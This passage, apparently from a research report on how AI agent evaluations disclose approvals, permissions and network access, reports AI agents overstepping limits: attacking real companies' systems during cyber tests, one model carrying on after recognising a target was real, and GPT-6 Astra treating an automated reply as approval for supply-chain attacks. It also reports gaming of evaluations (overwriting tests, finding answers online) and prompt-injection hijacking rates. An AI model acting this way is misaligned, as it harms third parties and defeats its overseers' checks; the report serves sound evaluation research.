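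Simon Willison, a developer who read the technical report, called the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and disabled classifiers, and noted that the agents had no network sandbox (Willison, 2026). UK AISI agrees that its configuration enabled the behaviour to some degree, but adds that in some runs the agents acted this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

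The incident shows what these models can do unprompted, but not how often they would do it in a deployed product. The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). There are good reasons to expect a lower rate among customers, since products normally run with the classifiers on and few customers ask for help with a hacking challenge that looks impossible. But the rate could also be higher, because a customer's agent may already have access to the user's email and code accounts and could do damage without creating new ones. UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

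### Simulated attacks and an automated reply

In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI tested Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers off, and the simulation involved no live systems.

Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

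The automated reply was in effect an approval policy, since a script answered every request and never refused. It could have affected the comparison between the models. Suppose a person had refused each request and Astra had always obeyed. Astra's attacks would have stopped in every run where it asked first, while Sol's rate would have stayed the same. For Astra to end up below Sol, it would have to have asked first in more than 78% of the runs in which it completed an attack:

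(29.2 − 6.3) / 29.2 = 78%

"Often" could mean more or less than that, so readers can't tell whether Astra would still look worse under a strict approver. OpenAI's own test of denied actions gives some support to the assumption that Astra would obey, since it never tried to get around the reviewer. But OpenAI used different tasks, and its reviewer told the agent not to try anything similar.

Customers' agents may also get different replies to approval requests. In an unattended run, Claude Code denies most actions that would need approval in Manual mode, but a company that builds its own harness could easily write an automated reply like UK AISI's. Whether the model requests approval also matters less in a product that enforces approval for risky actions, because the harness requests it.

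Unclear instructions only partly explain the result. After UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

The 29.2% therefore does not predict how often Astra will attack something in a customer's session. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but the test did not measure how well they do so. In this setting, Astra completed such attacks far more often than Sol when nothing stopped it. The 29.2% is not comparable with the 21% for Mythos 5, which counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including actions that failed.

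UK AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it thinks no one can get hurt. Some evaluators measure this awareness directly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from real deployment.

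### Credentials in the Zero Energy test

UK AISI reports that the models in Zero Energy started on a virtual machine with network access but no login credentials for the simulated company. They had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

UK AISI disclosed the setting its test was designed to examine, as developers tend to do. Readers can't make sense of a test of whether a model can gain administrator access unless they know what access the model started with.

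The phrase "no credentials" makes the task sound harder than it was, because a network misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes UK AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version of the range will test one starting position outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the extra access helped.

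The result is weak evidence about released products, because UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It is also weak evidence about companies with active defenders, because the range had automated endpoint protection but no security team or AI system responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

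UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, whereas the agents in the July incident had open internet access. According to its blog, AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October, between its reports on the July incident and Zero Energy. Comparing cyber results from before and after those changes requires checking each test's network setting, because internet access can help a model find tools or answers. A newer model tested without it may look weaker than it would have in July.

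### What happens when an agent asks

Anyone testing an agent has to decide how to treat it when it stops to ask for permission, as Astra did. The two joint studies handle this differently from UK AISI.

In the international exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, in nine languages. UK AISI announced the exercise in July 2025, so the models are now old. The report calls them only Model A and Model B, because the institutes wanted to improve their methods rather than rank products. The task lists total 158 tasks, half for each risk.

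All the tools were synthetic, so no action could affect the outside world. A tool for sending money, for example, only simulated the transfer. The agent could call any tool it had been offered or return a final answer, and the test design had no step where anyone confirmed an action. An agent passed if it asked for clarification when a harmless task was underspecified, such as a request to message one of several people with the same name.

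For underspecified tasks, Seah and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent could not call its tools. If someone repeated these tasks in a product with approvals, an unattended harness could deny the necessary calls and so lower the safety score of a model that had done nothing wrong.

Baek and colleagues' Singapore–Korea study tested three agents, without any attacker, on 12 routine tasks such as onboarding employees, processing refunds, and booking and paying for flights. The agents could question a simulated user, played by another language model that was instructed to answer briefly and directly. Korea's testers gave the agent a tool for questioning this user, while Singapore's harness alternated between the agent and the user.

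Most of the agent's tools ran on local servers with invented data. The testers could not easily reproduce Slack, so they connected the agent to a real workspace, where actual users could see its messages. Baek and colleagues deliberately did not filter the information the agent could reach. A code repository, for example, included unrelated files and its full history, and the agent had to decide what to open.

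The setup did not require confirmation for any action, including payments and messages to the real Slack workspace. The agent could choose to ask the simulated user. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely, and they often read or shared more information than a task required while completing it.

An enforced approval step could have changed those safety scores. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion "NA" if the action it concerns never happened, and leave it out of the safety percentage. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria, five of them about an email. If the agent sends the email and fails two of those five but passes everything else, it scores 80%. If an approver refuses the email, those five criteria drop out and the score rises to 100%, although the agent tried to send the same message. Baek and colleagues anticipated the general problem and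 also track how often criteria are marked "NA", which would reveal the difference.

The table applies the three approaches to an agent on the build server that asks before deleting the backups.

| Assessment | Reply to the agent's question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | None, as the question ends the run | Pass |
| Baek and colleagues | A model playing the user answers | Depends on what the simulated user says |
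| UK AISI's Astra simulation | An automated reply says to use its best judgement | Backups deleted if the agent takes this as approval |

The same cautious agent could look safe in one study and destructive in another. A simulated user is also a less predictable approver than a script. The problems Baek and colleagues found in their transcripts included role reversal by the user simulator, and a simulator that stops acting as the user cannot be relied on to approve or refuse anything sensibly.

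### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI reports attack success rates without mentioning approvals. It used AgentDojo, an open-source framework with simulated environments for office work, travel, Slack and banking. CAISI first published the results in January 2025. They cover a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. New attacks that CAISI developed with UK AISI specifically for this model raised the rate to 81%. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

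CAISI describes the agent's access mainly through the harm an attacker could cause. Once hijacked, the agent could email strangers, send the user's cloud files elsewhere or run a program in a Docker container that represented the user's computer. Readers can infer much of what the agent could access, but not whether it needed permission to use that access.

Because of that omission, CAISI's 81% attack success rate leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for a product. Claude Code's classifier has published miss rates from 5.7% to 81.0%, depending on the test cases. If nobody had to approve the agent's actions in CAISI's test, adding a classifier with those miss rates would leave between about 5% and 66% of attacks successful. This is only a rough illustration, since nobody has tested that classifier on these attacks.

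CAISI also published its changes to AgentDojo as open-source code, so readers could probably learn more about the configuration from the code than from the post. In its later review of cheating, CAISI explained in the text why it had allowed internet access on one of its benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI also attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release and got past several of its AI-based protections, with a success rate of about 50%. A successful attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. This result is closer to what customers face, because the product's protections were on. The possible damage would still depend on which accounts each customer had open.

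### METR's harnesses

METR takes particular care to keep its harnesses comparable because people use its time-horizon estimates to track progress over several years. If it switched to a better harness without saying so, the next model would seem to have improved more than it had. METR therefore uses a small set of harnesses and announces changes to its evaluation software. It also numbers the versions of its task suite, and the current one is Time Horizon 1.1.

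In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reports that the detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness, in which a model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Because METR names the harness, readers know not to compare the rate with one measured in Codex. METR also warns that the time-horizon measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating.

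METR lists what OpenAI provided for the evaluation, including the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. "Railfree" presumably means without some or all safeguards, but the list doesn't specify which. The guide may well specify sandbox and approval settings, but the list doesn't show which ones METR used.

For most of its capability results, METR would only need to add that no approval step blocked an action, and to state the agent's privileges and network access. Tests by Davidovich and colleagues showed that a tester could change the results by changing the agent's account, even if the harness stayed the same for years.

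In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its summary of the work. Access can also affect how much a model cheats. An agent can't look up a published answer without a network connection, or change a scoring script it has no permission to edit. Comparing cheating rates between evaluators would therefore require knowing what each evaluator's agents could access.

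METR already announces changes to its tasks and software, so it could report a change in permissions in the same place.

### What contracts allow evaluators to publish

Evaluators sometimes have information they cannot publish. METR discloses that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed review and approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

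A pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times reported in October (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*) that the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information.

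METR and Redwood also could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some previous evaluations. If a setting is missing from a summary published under such terms, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluators forgot it, left it out for brevity or had to remove it. The evaluators could prevent this by marking the item as withheld, but only if the contract let them. METR and Redwood said they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

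Contracts probably explain few of the gaps in the table, though. Terms like these mainly protect information the developer shares, such as details of its safeguards, but UK AISI was still able to say publicly that it had switched off cyber classifiers for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Evaluators usually choose the test accounts and write the replies to an agent's questions, so a developer would have little reason to object to a report describing either.

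## What academic agent benchmarks state

Academic groups have fewer reasons than third-party evaluators to leave settings out. They usually write their own harness, publish the code, and don't need a developer's permission to describe either. Their papers still omit much of what readers would need to repeat a test. A recent audit of those omissions doesn't cover permissions or approvals.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

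*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) started from two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi knew that the reports had used different harnesses, but they still didn't know which score to cite.

They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, reading each alongside the README and configuration files in its code repository. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four are static, meaning the model answers a question or writes a short program without tools. They scored each paper on up to five applicable fields, giving each field 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed), and took the mean as the paper's score.

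| Field | What a paper has to give | Mean, eight agent benchmarks | Mean, four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, number of passes, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
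| Failure breakdown | Counts of failures by category | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers scored 1 for its harness. Seven scored 0.5 and SWE-bench scored 0. All eight lacked a container digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents of the container image. Several gave only a tag, a label that a maintainer can later move to a different image.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness field slightly raises the agent benchmarks' mean, from 0.36 without it to 0.38 with it, although they suggest that it lowers the mean. The gap with the static benchmarks comes from the identity, cost and failure breakdown fields.

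SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in open-source software, shows how the scoring works:

- **Identity, 0.5.** The paper gives the number of problems (2,294) but no release tag or grader version.
- **Harness, 0.** It prompts the models directly and describes no tools or environment image.
- **Inference, 0.5.** It names the models, the sampling method and the single attempt per problem, but gives no date, and no inference engine for its open model.
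- **Cost, 0.** It reports the computing time for training its own model, but not for the test.
- **Failures, 0.** It describes typical errors without counting them.

(0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.20

Two of SWE-bench's grades could easily be different. Its score would be 0.25 if the harness field were treated as not applicable, since the paper puts no agent around the model. AgentBench, the highest-scoring agent paper at 0.70, got full marks for inference even though it also omits the date and the engine. SWE-bench would score 0.30 if its inference field were graded as leniently.

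A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could change two or three grades. If three static-benchmark grades each dropped by half a point, the gap would shrink from 0.28 to 0.19, so its direction is fairly secure for these twelve papers. The auditor relied on the abstracts and repositories for OSWorld and MLE-bench because the web versions of those papers had failed to convert.

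This pilot sample was chosen for familiarity and covers only the papers that introduced each benchmark. Later papers that run new agents on SWE-bench presumably describe their harnesses in more detail.

### What a perfect score would leave open

The audit includes a template for a manifest, a small file that the harness writes after each run. The harness section of the manifest records the scaffold's name and version, a hash of the system prompt, the tools, the maximum number of steps, and the container digest. The example describes an agent with three tools (`bash`, `edit` and `submit`) and a limit of 50 steps.

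The template has no entry for permission mode, approval policy, credentials, network access or safeguards. A paper could fill in every entry and score 1.0, and readers would still not know whether anyone had to approve the `bash` commands.

The container digest fixes the files in the image and the default user account, but a tester can choose a different account when starting the container and also decides then whether the container can reach the internet. Two runs with different accounts or internet access could therefore have identical manifests. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 15.3 points lower without its administrator's account.

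The template also sorts failures into refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong final states. If an approver denied a command and the task failed, the harness would have to log the failure under one of these headings, probably "tool error", which would make the denial look like the model's mistake.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to explain why capability scores disagree, and none of their eight agent benchmarks is primarily a safety test, so approvals may have seemed irrelevant. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and they recommend that harnesses record settings automatically. Their example patches for two open-source harnesses are about 30 lines each, so recording the permission mode as well would take little work.

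### Seven safety and security benchmarks

Safety benchmarks have more reason to describe approvals, because they count harmful actions. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 security test cases for prompt injection. Its agents work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentHarm as giving agents openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud, and testing whether they refuse.

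Two other benchmarks test agents on a computer desktop. OS-Harm covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour in environments modelled on OSWorld, according to *OSGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) adds isolated web platforms to OSWorld, so an attack can pass between a website and the operating system without harming anyone.

The remaining three test malicious skills on coding-agent products. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code CLI. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) uses Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), which adds images to the skills, uses Codex, Claude Code and a harness called DSH.

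The table applies the reading rule from the first section to the passages listed. A dash means the passage doesn't cover the item, although another part of the paper might.

| Benchmark | Passage graded | Permission mode | Approval policy | Credentials | Environment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Account in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
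| AgentHarm | Account in *StepGuard* | – | – | – | – | – |
| OS-Harm | Account in *OSGuard* | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| *RedTeamCUA* | Appendix C | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | Appendix G | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* | Section 3.2 | Stated (all actions run) | Stated (automatic) | – | Partly | – |
| *MMSkillRisk*, Claude Code runs | Appendix E.3 | Partly | Stated (none) | – | Partly | – |

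These grades show that a full statement can be short. One sentence in the August 2026 study of skill files gives the permission mode and the approval policy by reporting that both agents ran with every action approved automatically and no human approval. The grades can't show how often benchmark papers omit a setting, because the passages are short and three of them come from other papers.

*MMSkillRisk* reports that Claude Code ran non-interactively and skipped permission prompts inside a Docker container. It states that the results describe the systems as configured, not the products under their default interactive permission settings. Few of the assessments in the previous two sections state as plainly what their results don't show.

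The mode is not named, so it could be either `bypassPermissions` or `dontAsk`, which both skip prompts but have opposite effects. `bypassPermissions` is much more likely, because an agent in `dontAsk` could do little of the work. For DSH, the same appendix gives the mode as `danger-full-access` within the container.

*SkillSafetyBench* lists exact versions, including Codex 0.124.0, Claude Code 2.1.121 and Docker 29.3.0. Versions alone don't establish the defaults, but they narrow the options. Codex 0.124.0 predates the removal of the `untrusted` approval value, so a reader has to consider four possible values instead of three. A paper that included both a version list like this and a permission statement like the one in *MMSkillRisk* would leave little doubt about the first two parts of the configuration.

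None of the passages on coding-agent products lists the agent's accounts or keys, though these could directly affect the result of a test of malicious skills. An agent needs access to its model, often through a key stored in an environment variable, and commands that Codex runs on a local machine inherit such variables by default. A skill that searches for secrets might therefore find the testers' key. The same attack would fail if another group's setup kept the key out of reach.

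### Simulated tools and commercial products

Omitting the permission mode from a paper matters less when the testers built the harness and gave it no approval step. In the formula from the third section, the share of attempts that pass approval is then 1, and the score depends on what the model attempts and manages to complete. For most purposes, one sentence stating that the harness has no approval step would be enough.

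Some AgentDojo scores come from runs that include an approver. *StepGuard* runs AgentDojo with a guard model placed before tool execution, and measures both attack success and how much useful work the agent completes. A guard that decides whether an action may run is an approver, and Wu and colleagues found that adding one can sharply reduce harmful outcomes. The guard's presence is obvious in a paper about guard models, but readers can miss it if someone copies the score into a table headed "AgentDojo".

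A commercial product's permission mode can determine whether an attack is possible. If someone repeated the Claude Code runs in *MMSkillRisk* from a script in Manual mode, without allow rules, the harness would deny most edits and commands. Attacks that need the denied actions would fail, regardless of how susceptible the model was.

A benchmark that reported only attack success would give a high safety score to an agent whose harness blocked everything it tried to do. *MMSkillRisk* separately measures whether the agent completes the legitimate task. If attacks rarely succeed but the agent still completes its ordinary work, the model probably resisted them. If both rates are low, the harness may have blocked everything.

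Some researchers now treat approvals as something a benchmark should examine. *ATBench-Codex*, one of two benchmarks in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), covers the step-by-step records of agent runs. The paper describes the Codex setting as including approvals and runtime policy boundaries, along with code repositories, shells and patches. The paper states that a single shell command or software installation can be the decisive safety event, and approval steps exist to catch these kinds of action.

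### Whether code repositories fill the gaps

The audit's mean harness score of 0.44 already reflects information from the repositories, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored each paper and its repository together. The MLE-bench and OSWorld READMEs described the environment in more detail than the papers did, while the Mind2Web paper gave more detail on methods. Someone who reads only the paper or only the README can therefore get a different impression of the benchmark.

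Repositories also don't always specify an exact environment. MLE-bench gives the command for building its container, but running it at different times can produce different images. OSWorld's Docker instructions don't include a digest to identify the exact image.

When a benchmark uses simulated tools, a reader can fully determine from the code whether anything must approve a tool call before it runs. Few readers will trace a call through the program to check one number, which is a good reason to state in the paper whether approval is required.

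When the agent is a commercial product, the testers' repository can include the launch command and settings files, but the product's defaults are kept elsewhere and change between versions. *SkillSafetyBench* started its agents with version 0.1.45 of a launcher called Harbor. A reader could probably find the permission flags in that version, unless the testers overrode them.

Logs are better evidence than code because they record what the agent did. According to the study of skill files, its replication package contains the full log of each run. If those logs include the approval decisions, a reader could confirm that every action ran without an approval prompt.

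### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A benchmark can also report its settings fully and still measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding such faults and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether passing a task requires the intended skill, whether the grader recognises success correctly, and what the benchmark's paper reports about the benchmark's weaknesses. Seven benchmarks had faults in task design, seven in grading, and all ten fell short on reporting.

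Six of the items concern tools and the environment. Two of them deal with outside services that become unavailable during a test. For the other four, the individual assessments give these totals:

| Item | Benchmarks that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testers specify tool versions | 3 of 10 | MLE-bench's prompt does not give the Python or PyTorch version |
| Testers clear leftover data between runs | 1 of 10 | BIRD neither resets its database nor makes it read-only |
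| The agent cannot reach the answers | 2 of 10 | SWE-Lancer lets the agent overwrite the tests |
| The setup does not change over time | 1 of 10 | OSWorld's graders depend on live web pages |

SWE-Lancer, which pays notional fees for freelance programming tasks, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent can list and replace the archive's files without the password, so it could swap in a test that always passes and score 100% without fixing anything. In OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks and lowered one leading open-source agent's score by 28 points.

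These results describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and their maintainers may have fixed some of the faults since.

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 43 items, none of which mentions approval modes, permission modes or credentials. The isolation item covers only whether the agent can reach the answers. A setup that gave the agent an administrator's account and live email access would satisfy it as long as the agent could not reach the answers.

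Whether an agent is isolated from the answers depends on who runs the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench both passed Zhu and colleagues' isolation item because the agent could not reach the files or container holding the answers. CAISI later reviewed its own logs and found agents looking up answers to both benchmarks online. Zhu and colleagues had assessed the benchmarks' own containers, but a tester can undo that isolation by giving the agent internet access.

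Cybench passed the item on tool versions partly because the agent can check the versions during the test. This helps the agent, but readers of the paper can't learn the versions that way.

Zhu and colleagues examined whether benchmark scores reflect ability, and one of their findings suggests that approvals can distort those scores. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. An agent would also pass them if the harness denied its every action, and its 38% score would look like modest ability even though it didn't measure the model's ability.

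Another item on the checklist is whether graders check for unwanted side effects. OSWorld failed this item because it checks only the parts of the computer that matter to the task. Such a grader would score the second night on the build server as a success, because the test suite passed and the grader would not check for the backups.

### Holding the harness constant

Researchers can avoid some of these reporting problems by running every model in the same setup. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They use "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and control loop around a model, and "harness" for the larger system that launches and logs the runs.

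Each scaffold has one function that accepts a task and returns an answer. The system copies the task's files into an execution environment, runs the scaffold there, logs every call to the model, and grades the answer. A translation layer lets the same scaffold call models from different providers. Two models in the same scaffold therefore get the same tools and the same approval rules, if any, even if nobody writes them down. Commercial products don't guarantee this. For example, Claude Code falls back to Manual mode for older models.

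Such comparisons had been rare. Only two of the nine benchmarks had earlier results for at least four of these models in the same scaffold.

Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some models. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Which developer's models score higher may therefore depend on the scaffold testers choose. Scaffolds built for a benchmark also beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

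The system can run on the tester's own machine without a sandbox, in a Docker container, or on a cloud virtual machine. Anyone reusing it should report which environment they chose, because an agent on the tester's own machine could reach files and keys that a fresh container would not hold.

Kapoor and colleagues also published their logs, which record behavior that the scores don't reflect. A web agent scores zero whether it gives up or leaks a user's credit card details. In the airline tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. A customer who had to approve each payment might have caught that, so the same agent could do less damage in a product that required this approval. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's published answers online.

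An automated search of the logs also found a fault that was not obvious from the public code. The official τ-bench repository includes an agent that learns from worked examples, and some of those examples came from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded the results.

Using the same scaffold doesn't guarantee that every run tests the same model. The provider Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the newer version was released, so runs before and after the switch tested different models. Most configurations had only one run because repeated trials cost too much, so small differences between models may be noise. The scores are old because the models date from 2025, but their age doesn't affect the case for a shared scaffold.

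### What a simulated environment can compare

Simulated tools let researchers study the model without requiring approval for its actions. In AgentDojo, sending money or forwarding an email changes only simulated records, so testers can safely allow every action. Fixed checks inspect those records, for example to see whether the money moved, so no second model has to judge the outcome.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo also gives the model each injected task as an ordinary request. If the model can't complete the task when asked directly, its failure to carry out the attack is not evidence of resistance. An approval step would add another way for an attack to fail, and a score based on the final records would not distinguish attacks blocked by that step from attacks the model resisted. This is a good reason to leave approvals out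 when studying the model.

This design is well suited to comparing models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo task suites, with the same scoring and with sampling randomness set to zero. Such a test can show that one model resisted these attacks more often than another when both had these tools. Researchers can compare two attacks or two defences in the same way if nothing else changes.

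Attack success rates on AgentDojo are also comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark, because the set of test cases may differ. The 2024 paper has 629 security test cases, while the 2026 study of automated attacks counts more than 900 combinations of user task and injected task.

A simulated result is much weaker evidence about how often a product will cause harm. Suppose two models carry out 10% and 2% of the injected tasks. If a customer's approver stopped 89% of each model's attempts, the rates would fall to 1.1% and 0.2%, and the second model would still be five times safer. But the approver might not stop the same share for both. If the second model's few attempts were subtle and the approver missed them all, its rate would stay at 2%, above the first model's 1.1%.

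In OpenAI's tests of computer use at work, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol without the confirmation policy and slightly better with it. These differences could be noise, but they give no reason to assume that the models will rank the same once a product adds approvals.

Benchmarks could narrow this gap by recording attempted actions as well as final results. *OSGuard* evaluates the safety of both single actions and whole runs, using ordinary tasks with no attacker. Most approvers also judge one action at a time, so if a benchmark listed the harmful actions a model attempted, another group could run its own approver on them and estimate how many it would approve.

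## Whether the stated configuration is the one that ran

Under the reading rule, a stated setting earns credit without being tested, so a report can earn full marks and still be wrong. In 2026, several cyber evaluations ran with internet access that the developers believed was off. That year, two researchers also found that Claude's chat product skipped an approval that the user's setting appeared to require.

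### Evaluations with an open connection

In late July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained access to outside organisations' real systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by the testing company Irregular, had a live internet connection that neither company knew about.

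If Anthropic had described these tests in a system card in June, it would presumably have written "no internet access", and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

OpenAI gives the same explanation for a case involving one of its own models. On 29 July, Irregular informed OpenAI that the model had exploited a real website during an exercise, although the testers had told it that it had no internet access. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation.

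Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosed incidents to one issue, unintended internet access in its test environment, and says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Both figures count only runs in which a model did something to a real system. Neither company reports how many runs had an open connection but a model that stayed inside the simulation, although the stated configuration was just as wrong in those runs.

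Anthropic's first count of incidents was also too low. The review covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and it relied on an AI agent to search for them. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic came across these in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the wider search found no further cases. All four incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner.

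The cause is less clear than the phrase "one underlying issue" suggests. Irregular says the issue originated in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Anthropic describes the cause both as a misconfiguration and as a misunderstanding with its partner. If Irregular meant to close the internet connection and failed, only a technical test would have caught the error. If the two companies had different ideas of what the setup should be, a shared written description might have been enough to catch the problem. A misunderstanding is plausible because Irregular considers controlled internet access essential to some realistic tests. Irregular plans to document each setup with its customers.

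Two of Irregular's customers independently reported that the connection was open when it should have been closed, so that fact is well supported. But Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", which is a fair criticism of Irregular's explanation.

### Misconfiguration, breach and deliberate access

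People often discuss these incidents with two others from the same summer, but the stated network setting failed differently in one and did not fail in the other. In OpenAI's internal tests before the Hugging Face incident, the models broke through isolation that was in place. In the other case, UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also makes clear.

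| Evaluation | Intended network access | What happened | Was the intended setting in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's, for several developers | None | The connection was open from the start | No |
| OpenAI's internal tests | Restricted | Models broke through the restriction | At the start, but not throughout |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | Open | Agents took unsanctioned actions online | Yes |

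Testing the connection beforehand would probably have exposed the error in Irregular's environment. OpenAI's environment could have passed the same test, because the restriction worked until the models attacked it. OpenAI needed to monitor the run itself. There was no discrepancy to detect at UK AISI.

An unnoticed connection can also change a test's result. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company of the same name instead. The flag was not there, so the open connection may have lowered the model's score. In another run, a connection could raise the score by letting the agent download tools. Neither developer reports in its account of the incidents whether it corrected any scores.

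Findings about propensity depend on what the testers told the agent as well as on what was true. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and accepts that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. A report that corrected only the network setting would still omit the false instruction the models were given.

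### An approval that did not happen

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They used a walkthrough, which means working through an application's screens as a user would. For each agent, they started from a clean environment with an account created for the study and looked for permission settings. They then granted a small amount of access, such as to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and asked the agent to do tasks that needed it. They repeated the tasks under each setting in a fresh session, then revoked the access and checked whether it was gone.

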